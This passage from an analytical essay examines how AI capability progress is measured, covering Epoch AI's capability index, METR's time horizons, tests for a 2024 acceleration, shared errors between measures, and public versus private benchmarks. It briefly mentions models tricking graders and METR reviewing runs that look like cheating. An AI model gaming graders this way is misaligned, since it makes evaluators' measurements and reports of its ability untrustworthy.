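The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

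### Precision at the top of each scale

Both scales are least precise for the strongest models, which are usually the ones people care about most. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-5.1 had an ECI of 149.6, with a 90% interval about 2 points wide. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it, so the data don't show which of the four was best. An interval of more than 6 points equals over five months of progress at the recent pace.

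Some benchmarks are close to saturated. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page gives best scores of 96% on ARC-AGI-2 and 95% on a set of game puzzles. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so it has to keep adding harder tests. But few models do well on a new hard test at first, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the test's difficulty. Later results can then change the scores of models that nobody has retested. GPT-5.1 now scores 151 on the combined scale, and the best model scores 173.

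Time horizons have a similar problem, since few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. METR's estimate was 91 minutes for OpenAI's o3, with an interval of 46 to 163 minutes, and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's horizon fall when its results improve. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

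### Testing an index with a benchmark left out of it

Faults in benchmarks also affect an index built from them. Epoch AI acknowledges that if developers fitted their newest models to many public tests at once, the ECI of those models would be too high. A later-built benchmark can reveal this if researchers hold it out of the data that determine each model's C.

They first estimate every model's capability from the other benchmarks. They then use the older models' scores on the new test to estimate its difficulty and slope, predict the newer models' scores, and compare the predictions with the actual scores.

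Suppose older models with capabilities of 140 and 150 score 20% and 40% on the new test. Their log-odds differ by about 1 over 10 points of capability, so the slope is about 0.1 and the difficulty is about 154. A newer model at 160 should then score about 65%. If it scores 52%, the formula gives it a capability of about 155 on this test, which is a gain of about 5 points over the model at 150 instead of 10.

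The curve has to be fitted without the newer model's score. If the program had only the models at 150 and 160, it could match their scores of 40% and 52% with a slope of 0.05 and a difficulty of 158. The shortfall would disappear, because the program would attribute it to the test. Adding a later-built benchmark to an index is therefore a much weaker check than holding it out.

Predictions are also uncertain for a model stronger than all those used to fit the curve. If the model at 140 had scored 23% instead of 20%, the prediction for the model at 160 would fall from 65% to 60%. The index value of 160 could also be off by 3 points either way, and that alone would put the expected score anywhere from 57% to 71%.

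If a test has 200 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is 3.5 points, too small to explain a 13-point shortfall. But scores also scatter around the curve for other reasons. Epoch AI's fit starts from a rough guess that this scatter is about 10 points for a score near 50%, then estimates the actual amount for each benchmark. With a scatter of 10 points, a 13-point shortfall would be unremarkable for one model, but the same average shortfall across five newer models would be nearly three standard errors if their deviations were independent.

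Ho and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. Their original index did not include METR's time horizons, so they could check how well it predicted them. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks that had enough data. This is good evidence that the index measures something broader than its own tests. But they chose the 60% at random, not by age, so the result doesn't show whether the newest models fell short of the prediction. Epoch AI has since added time horizons to the ECI, so they can no longer serve as a held-out test of the published version.

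The published figures allow a rough check of the fitted line against individual models. The line predicts a horizon of 181 minutes for GPT-5, and METR measured 137. However, 181 minutes is within METR's interval, and the index score came from high reasoning effort while METR's result came from medium. For Claude Opus 4, the line predicts 43 minutes, and METR measured 86.

### When a shortfall reflects a different mix of skills

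Anthropic's models may do better than predicted on METR's tasks because they are unusually good at software. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models also beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, but that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern, so a single capability score can't describe both kinds of model correctly.

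According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most people score near 100% on ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single index can rank people above these models on one benchmark and below them on the other, so the project scores each model on four capabilities instead of one.

A newer model may therefore score lower than expected on one held-out test because its developer concentrated on other skills. Suppose a model is placed at 160 mainly because of its scores on coding benchmarks, and the later-built test consists of questions about images. A score of 52% instead of the expected 65% could mean that the model is weak at vision, even if nobody had tuned it to any test.

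When a model scores below its prediction on a new image test, researchers can use older image tests to judge whether the cause is a different skill mix or earlier gains that were test-specific. If the model also scores below its prediction on the older tests, a different skill mix is the likelier cause. If it falls short only on the new test, its earlier gains were probably test-specific. Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity could help with such comparisons in those fields. Several held-out tests in different fields would be better still, since a change of skill mix should put some scores above their predictions and others below, while fitting to public tests should put most of them below.

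### Choosing between one line and two

Test-specific gains could easily create a false change of pace. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year before some date and 15 points a year after it. If only half of the later gains also appeared on held-out tests, the later pace would be 7.5 points a year and the apparent acceleration would disappear.

To look for a change of pace in an index, analysts usually compare a single straight line with two lines that meet at a break date, τ:

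capability = α + βt + γ × max(0, t − τ)

The pace is β before the break and β + γ after it, so the slope ratio is (β + γ) / β. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, since γ can be zero. Analysts therefore penalise the extra parameters. Two common measures, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, are

AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. With 17 data points, moving from two parameters to four adds 4 to the AIC and 5.7 to the BIC, so two lines score better than one only if they fit the points much better.

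An analyst who tries thousands of break dates and keeps the best one has many more chances to find a break by luck than one who tests a single month because they knew in advance why progress might have changed then. Counting the date as one extra parameter probably doesn't fully correct for this.

To measure how often such a search gives a false alarm, Ho and colleagues generated data in which the true pace never changed. Their method still found an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. It was much better at catching real changes, and under moderate noise it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study, not as proof.

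Predicting unseen data is a stricter test. The analyst fits a curve to the models released up to some date, predicts the scores of models released in the following months, then adds one more model and repeats. A curve that bends only to follow noise will tend to predict badly. But the analyst still chooses which curves to try, often already knowing the later scores.

The choice of models can also change the result. Analysts often keep only the models that set a new record on release. This tracks the best available technology, but it also favours lucky scores, and a developer who splits one large advance into five releases adds five data points instead of one. Analysts can instead use only the main numbered releases, or record the best available score on each day so that a month with many releases doesn't count extra. If the result depends on this choice, the claim of a change in pace is weak.

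### Epoch AI's studies of acceleration

Epoch AI's first study covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch AI kept the 17 that set a new record and tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in the trend. The best was April 8, 2024. The ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

The two-line fit had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for one line, and a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4. The AIC favours two lines by odds of about 13 to 1, even after the penalty for the extra parameters. Epoch AI also resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, and the two-line fit had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

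The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Scores for models released before 2023 are especially imprecise, but Epoch AI says leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions.

The same study found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024. That slope ratio of 1.4 is within the ECI's interval for the size of the change, but October is later than its interval for the date. METR's original paper had already suggested that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, which would be a speed-up of 75%. Both scales point to faster progress from some time in 2024, but they don't agree closely on when it began or how large it was. Their agreement may also not be independent,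 since time horizons are now one of the ECI's inputs.

Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which developers train with heavy reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. However, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The fitting method may explain some of the gap because it requires the two lines to meet. If capability jumped suddenly in September, the steeper line in the best fit would start earlier to reach the new level in time. The record score also rose by less than 1 point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so progress may have looked unusually slow just before the break.

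Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) deals with several of these problems. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from one straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, and compared how well they predicted the results of models released up to six months later. Its main conclusions held across four ways of selecting the models.

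Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once or has kept rising. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

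The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, which is not the kind of work that recent reinforcement learning has focused on. The result may also reflect a lack of data, since the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. It is weak evidence that progress on such tasks stayed steady, but it counts against the idea that every ability sped up together.

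The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Epoch AI updated the ECI result in a shorter analysis in September 2026. It found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. The trend line for reasoning models was already about 5 points higher in September 2024.

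| Analysis | Measure | Pace before | Pace after | Slope ratio | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Original index | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | ECI | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | METR time horizon (log) | Not given | Not given | 1.4 | October 2024 |
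| Epoch AI, September 2026 | ECI, split by type of model | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 | First reasoning models, September 2024 |

The first, second and fourth rows share most of their data, so their similar ratios mainly show that the choice of method made little difference.

The September analysis also forecast that, if the best reasoning models kept improving at the same pace, the next record in early December 2026 would be about 169, with a 90% range from 165 to 175. The current best score of 173 is above the central forecast. It is within the range only if the model came out after about mid-October, because the top of the range was below 173 until then. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI has refitted the index with new data, and one high score is too little evidence of a second acceleration.

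### Are the points on the scale equal?

A slope ratio is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis argues that this is true of the ECI only by assumption. Under a logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other S-shaped curves would give different distances between the same models. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve.

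The 2024 acceleration could depend heavily on how the scale is spaced. If each point above 127, roughly the record in April 2024, counted for slightly more than half as much as a point below it, Epoch AI's two lines would become one straight line, and every model would keep its rank.

The same problem affects time horizons. They rise in a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale but curve steeply upwards when plotted in minutes. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 293 minutes in a later version of its data, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it was 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between these two models would be a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic scale, but it doesn't establish that each doubling is an equal step in capability.

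Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On the original index, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may have been double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, but many people had found the earlier advance more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that sparse data for older models or the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 could explain the difference. Lewis's explanation is that distances on the index never measured impressiveness.

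One reply is that the broad picture does not depend on the exact curve. Lewis accepts this and notes that the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. It would also be a strange coincidence if the scale's units changed at exactly the level models had reached in April 2024.

Lewis's answer to that second point is that new benchmarks may have tilted the index towards the skills reasoning models are best at, just as those models arrived. Many benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In support, Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 or later have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and that WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, has a shallow slope. Something similar may have happened when models moved from the short tasks in METR's collection to the longer ones.

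Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may be steeper, in which case the method accounts for their slopes correctly and the acceleration is real. A natural test would be to refit the index separately on older and newer benchmarks, but Lewis did not try it because the data are already so sparse that noise might hide a real change. Holding out later-built tests of other skills, such as writing or vision, would avoid that problem. If reasoning models matched their predicted scores on those tests too, the tilt would be a much less convincing explanation.

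Other conclusions don't require equal units. In the discussion of *General capability*, Lewis grants that models which do better on one test tend to do better on the others, so it makes sense to call one model more capable than another in general. It also makes sense to compare how long two developers took to cover the same part of the scale. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI took 21 months to get from GPT-4, at 126.2, to o1, at 142.7. DeepSeek went from 124.6 to 139.7 in about eight months, between May 2024 and January 2025. No OpenAI model before o1 had passed 139.7, so DeepSeek covered nearly the same range in less than half the time.

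That comparison holds under any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order. It is weaker evidence about the pace of the leading models, because a developer that follows others can learn from their methods and results. The leading models pass each level only once, so any measure of a change in their pace compares different parts of the scale.

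## Judging whether two measurement systems are independent

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both show AI progress speeding up in 2024, and Epoch AI presents the two results as consistent. Their agreement is strong evidence of a speedup only if the two systems would probably have disagreed had progress not sped up. A shared error, one that pushes both measurements in the same direction, can make them agree when both are wrong.

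### Five kinds of independence

The easiest check is whether different organisations produced the two results. Separate staff and funding protect against a common motive and against one team's mistakes in analysis. They don't help if both organisations use the same leaked questions, so the questions need to be separate too. Even separate questions can test the same skill, and practice on that skill will then raise both scores. Both organisations will also overestimate the pace of progress if they give newer models better tools or use graders that newer models can trick.

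Independence from what developers optimise for is the hardest kind to get. If developers concentrate on tasks that a computer can check, scores on any two measurement systems built from such tasks will tend to rise together, whoever runs them.

| Kind of independence | What to check | The ECI and METR's time horizon | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Shared staff, funders or data | Separate organisations, though Epoch AI uses METR's results | Largely |
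| Questions | Tasks that count in both systems | Time horizons are one of the many benchmarks in the ECI | Largely |
| Skills tested | Whether one skill could raise both | METR tests software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The ECI is broader but leans towards mathematics and programming | Partly |
| Set-up and grading | Who runs the models, with what tools and graders | METR runs every model itself. The ECI mixes Epoch AI's runs with outside leaderboards and developers' reports | Partly |
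| What developers optimise for | Whether the same training would raise both | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks probably raises both | No |

Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI and some of its researchers helped write it, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, but Epoch AI has full rights over the index. This connection seems unlikely to have produced a false speed-up in 2024.

The two organisations also collect their results differently, so a fault in one's procedure would not automatically appear in the other's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small practice set, runs each main task six times and has several people review any runs that look like cheating. Choosing a scaffold for each model helps to show what it can do, but the set-up can then change along the trend. Some of the ECI's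 scores come from developers, who may publish only flattering ones. Epoch AI limits that problem by adding its own runs and scores from independent leaderboards, which report unfavourable results as well as favourable ones.

METR, like Epoch AI, acknowledges that developers' training can affect its results. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that developers can also train on anything a computer can grade. To completely avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to write tasks more realistic than the ones developers train on, which is hard.

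### How much a second result adds

Bayes' rule shows how much this dependence matters. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks a speed-up is as likely as not, and that each system would show one 90% of the time if it is real and 30% of the time if it isn't. A false-alarm rate of 30% is plausible, since the search method Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data found a false acceleration in 38% of cases. If the first system shows a speed-up, that multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 and raises the probability from 50% to 75%. If the second system also shows one and is independent of the first, the odds triple again and the probability rises to 90%.

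Now suppose that the systems might share a fault. Once the first has shown a speed-up, the second will also show one 95% of the time if the speed-up is real and 80% of the time if it isn't. The second result then multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the probability from 75% to 78%.

A shared fault can produce that 80% without being very likely. Suppose that, when progress is steady, there is a 23% chance of a fault that makes both systems show a speed-up, and that each system otherwise gives a separate false alarm about 9% of the time. Each system's overall false-alarm rate is then 30%, and the second system will repeat the first one's false alarm 80% of the time. Adding more systems with the same fault would not help much. Even if ten of them agreed, and none could ever miss a real speed-up, the probability that the speed-up was real could not rise above 81%.

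Disagreement between dependent systems is much more informative than agreement. If the second system here had shown no speed-up, the probability would have fallen from 75% to 43%. Epoch AI's WeirdML index did show no acceleration, although it had too little early data to be a reliable test. If it had a 50% chance of detecting a real speed-up and a 20% chance of showing a false one, its result would lower the probability from 78% to 69%. These inputs are only illustrative. A speed-up could also be real in mathematics and programming but absent from tasks like WeirdML's.

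### A shared error in the 2024 speed-up

Lewis proposes a specific error that the ECI and the time horizon could share. The newer benchmarks in the ECI, which lean towards reasoning, separate models more sharply than the older ones, and METR's collection has a similar transition between easier and harder tasks. About a quarter of METR's tasks, the shortest ones, are single software actions from a set called SWAA, and most of the others are longer tasks from a set called HCAST. The trend in METR's scores bends upwards when models have solved about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin.

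Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because a model has to complete every step. If it completes each of n steps with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. When p rises from 95% to 98%, the score on single-step tasks rises by 3 points, but the score on 20-step tasks rises from 36% to 67%. A steady improvement could therefore look slow on SWAA and fast on HCAST. According to Lewis, something similar happened in the ECI when researchers began "giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models".

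Some details fit this account. METR's original paper found a steeper trend when it used HCAST alone. In Epoch AI's mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the later ones, and the bend in the index looks smaller than the ECI's, though Lewis admits this last comparison may be wishful. The steeper slopes of newer benchmarks could also have a simpler cause. Most of the tested models are recent, with an ECI near 150, so their scores on much easier or harder benchmarks are too close to the maximum or minimum to estimate the slope well.

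The best reply is that METR's scale is based on how long tasks take people. If one model completes half of all one-hour tasks and its successor completes half of all two-hour tasks, the horizon has doubled, however sharply success falls on longer tasks. The formula for multi-step tasks supports this. If a model completes each step with probability p, its 50% horizon is about 0.69 / (1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon, whether it is short or long. If the error rate halved every seven months, the horizon would double every seven months, and the trend would not bend where the HCAST tasks begin.

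METR fits one curve to both sets of tasks, which could distort the result near the task length where the two sets meet. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the measure's weaknesses, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line, and another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length. Both still found exponential growth, but neither reported whether the trend still bent in 2024. A third commenter calculated that models' average success falls by 7.2 points per doubling of task length with SWAA included and by 7.6 points without it. If HCAST separated models much more sharply than SWAA, the difference between these figures would probably be bigger, although averaging over models of different ability could hide it.

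Human completion times are also less reliable for the longest tasks. METR cites a warning from staff member Tom Cunningham that most of these times are only estimates. If the estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

This reply supports the claim that time horizons grew faster. It supports less strongly the claim that general capability grew faster, because doublings of the time horizon need not be equal steps in capability. Lewis's objection is stronger for the ECI, which has no outside scale like human working time. But a tilt towards reasoning isn't necessarily an error if the abilities people care about depend more on reasoning as tasks become harder.

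Epoch AI could test the objection by recalculating each model's ECI using only benchmarks that existed before the model. If the speed-up disappeared without a large loss of precision, that would be strong evidence of a shared error. If the speed-up remained, Lewis's explanation would be less likely, but training on checkable tasks could still have raised both the ECI and the time horizon. It is therefore reasonable to treat the two measures as partly dependent even if Lewis is wrong about the join.

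### METR's trends in other fields

METR's own tasks cover only a few kinds of work, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Each benchmark had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long its tasks take people. Where METR had results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted the horizon and the steepness of the curve together. Where it had only an overall percentage, it assumed the average steepness from its own tasks and found the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this rougher method usually gave horizons within 25% of the original ones.

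Horizons were at least 50 minutes, and in some cases more than 200, for science questions, mathematics contests, programming contests and software work. They doubled every two to six months. METR's software tasks, on which horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024, were therefore not an outlier. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind.

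Tesla's self-driving system, the only case in which METR used something other than a benchmark, improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. With only one such case, we can't tell whether driving is a harder field for AI or progress looks faster on benchmarks than elsewhere.

The study is good evidence that fast growth is not limited to METR's questions. It is weaker evidence on the other kinds of independence, because the same organisation fitted the same kind of curve to benchmarks that are mostly cheap to run and easy to grade. METR warns that researchers may also write benchmarks mainly for fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave out fields with slower progress. The study also doesn't confirm the 2024 speed-up, because it mainly compares recent growth rates.

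Task length was not a usable measure of difficulty on every benchmark. On Video-MME, a test of understanding videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that weak relationship would put the model's 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video. METR left Video-MME out of its main analysis under a general rule that excluded any benchmark where, for most models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

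### A government trend in cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own time-horizon measure, based on cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, in February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a comparable doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. Task length grows about 5.9-fold a year at the first rate and 7.2-fold at the second.

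AISI is a separate organisation with its own tasks and set-up. It gives every model the same simple scaffold and the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the points on its trend are easier to compare with each other than METR's are. Results under this limit understate what models can do, and because newer models gain the most from a larger budget, AISI's figure may also understate the pace of improvement. The two systems are less independent in the skills they test, since METR's collection also includes cybersecurity tasks, and in developers' incentives, since developers can train models on many similar problems with checkable solutions.

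The close match between 4.7 and 4.2 months is also less precise than it looks. AISI's estimate was 8 months in November 2025. Leaving any one model out of the February data gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so new results changed the estimate far more than removing a single model does. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend, but the tests were nearly too easy to measure them. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt.

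### Whether training on known task types raises METR's horizon

*How to game the METR plot* argues that developers could raise the horizons METR measures without making their models better at long tasks in general. During 2025, the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's collection had only 14 tasks of that length. The paper that introduced HCAST describes each task, and those in this range are mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning work. A developer could buy or generate similar tasks and add them to post-training. It could do this without intending to affect METR's results, because companies already want models to be good at such work.

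Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how a few tasks can affect the estimate. It completed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on them for safety reasons. If so, the horizon partly reflected Anthropic's choice of what to train on, and a later change in that choice could look like faster progress.

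Lewis estimates that each 6 points of total score on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The original collection had about 170 tasks. If all of them counted equally, targeted training that let a model solve two more would lengthen its horizon by about 15%, and going from solving none of the 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range to solving all of them would multiply it by about 2.6. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's original paper, so those 14 tasks alone are unlikely to explain the rise. But practice on cybersecurity and machine learning would also help with shorter and longer tasks in the collection, so targeted training could have a larger effect than this calculation suggests.

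The essay also suggests that METR's logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. This part of the argument is weak because other curves give a similar trend. The METR employee who tried one gave a simpler explanation, which is that the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of human time and models' total scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. The trend also depends on when models solve the tasks. If scores had stopped rising for a year, the horizon would have stopped growing whatever curve METR used.

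The more serious charge is that METR measures just what developers train for, and the available replies answer it only partly. Developers may know the topics without having the tasks, and METR runs downloadable models only through providers that promise not to keep its private tasks. Defenders also point to the six-year trend and to similar growth on other datasets. But knowing the topics is enough for targeted practice, and many of the other datasets cover fields that developers also target. METR stands by its estimate of the long-run rate of progress on software and research tasks and advises against relying on any one model's horizon. The critique leaves that narrower claim mostly intact, but it is a strong reason not to treat the same curve as a measure of how quickly AI is improving at every kind of work.

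### Trends on public and private benchmarks

Comparing public with private tests is another way to vary the questions. If leaked questions caused most of the rise in public scores, private tests should show a different trend. A comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, measured how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. For each score level, usually 5 points apart, it counted the months between the first closed model to reach that level and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed them 4.3 months later.

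The two sets of benchmarks had no questions in common but showed similar trends. In both, the gap between open models and the leading models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew. But open models were about four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost half.

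Training on public tests, or on close imitations of them, would explain the difference. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. But the private tests may also exaggerate the gap. Evaluators who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside providers, which sometimes serve the models badly. Running a closed model usually exposes the questions to its developer. The private set also includes all three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests in the comparison, so the public and private sets tested different skills.

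The similar trends are therefore useful evidence about the direction of change but poor evidence about its size. They were also measured with the same method and on many of the same models. If public tests had overstated open models' performance by the same number of months throughout, the trend in the gap would still be right, but if the overstatement had grown over time, open models' progress would have looked too fast.

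Results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) support the same conclusion. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, its V4 Pro model matched American models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the result. It also ran the model on servers it controlled, which avoids the problem of outside providers.

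| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | No | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity contests) | Yes | 32% | 71% |

The widest gap in the table is on the cybersecurity benchmark, which is public, so DeepSeek V4 Pro may have been weak at some kinds of work whether or not the test was secret. That makes the first two rows weaker evidence than they seem that DeepSeek had fitted its model to public tests. CAISI estimated the model's cybersecurity score from a subset of the problems, but the resulting error would have to be very large to close the 39-point gap.

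CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar contrast for another Chinese open-weight model. Z.ai, the developer, placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19.0 percentage points on PortBench (41.7% to 60.7%) and by 11.8 points on SWE-bench Verified (75.3% to 87.1%). In log-odds, both gaps are about 0.8. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. The choice of comparison model can therefore determine whether a private test appears to show that a public score is inflated.

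CAISI's combined scale helps with this, because its latest chart covers many models and benchmarks. It puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. CAISI reports how far Chinese models trail American ones but gives no comparable figure for how quickly either group is improving, so its results can't confirm the 2024 speed-up.

### A change of index at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, made its Intelligence Index much more private in October 2026. In version 5, private tests or tests with hidden answers carry 60% of the weight. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, up from a gap of 3 points in the previous version. Kimi's maker, Moonshot, had not yet released the model's weights. The best model that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

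Artificial Analysis changed much more than the secrecy of the questions, so the 9-point drop can't be treated as the amount by which public questions had inflated scores. It removed three tests, which covered professional work, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. It added FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to real software projects, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of research tasks in a command-line environment. It also revised three other tests and set new weights.

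The biggest differences between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leaders were on public tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists both Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, as public. Kimi scored 34% on the first and 37% on the second, while Opus 5.5 scored 59% and 68%. With weights of 15% and 10%, these two tests account for almost 7 of the 12 points between the models, and private questions can't explain that part of the gap. But Terminal-Bench-Science is new, so developers had little time to practise on it, and its wide gap could still partly reflect earlier practice on older tests.

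Another revision would have widened the gap even without leaks. CritPt v2, a physics test, has 70 questions, but Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. On the remaining 40, Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Kimi 45%, a difference of 16 points. If both models also solved all 30 dropped questions, the difference on the full test would be 9 points.

The whole scale also seems to have stretched. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points in the old version to 29 in the new one, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. Leaked answers are an unlikely cause, since each comparison involves a single model. A stretch of that size would widen a 3-point gap between two models to about 4 to 6 points, so it could explain some of the increase but probably not most of it. To separate the effect of secrecy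 from the other changes, Artificial Analysis would need to run the same models on public and private versions of one test, with questions of matched difficulty and the same tools and grading.

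## Checking the trend against unsolved problems and real work

The answer key to even a private test can leak, but an unsolved problem has no answer key, so a model that solves one can't be recalling the solution from its training data. If the model writes its proof in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, a program can check every step, which leaves little room for lenient grading.

### Two theorems from November 2026

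On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from an n × n table of numbers. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a polynomial in n. For the permanent, the number grows at least as fast as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) by Anthropic's proof and exp(c × (log n)^(5/4)) by OpenAI's, where c is a constant, and both rates are faster than any polynomial. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

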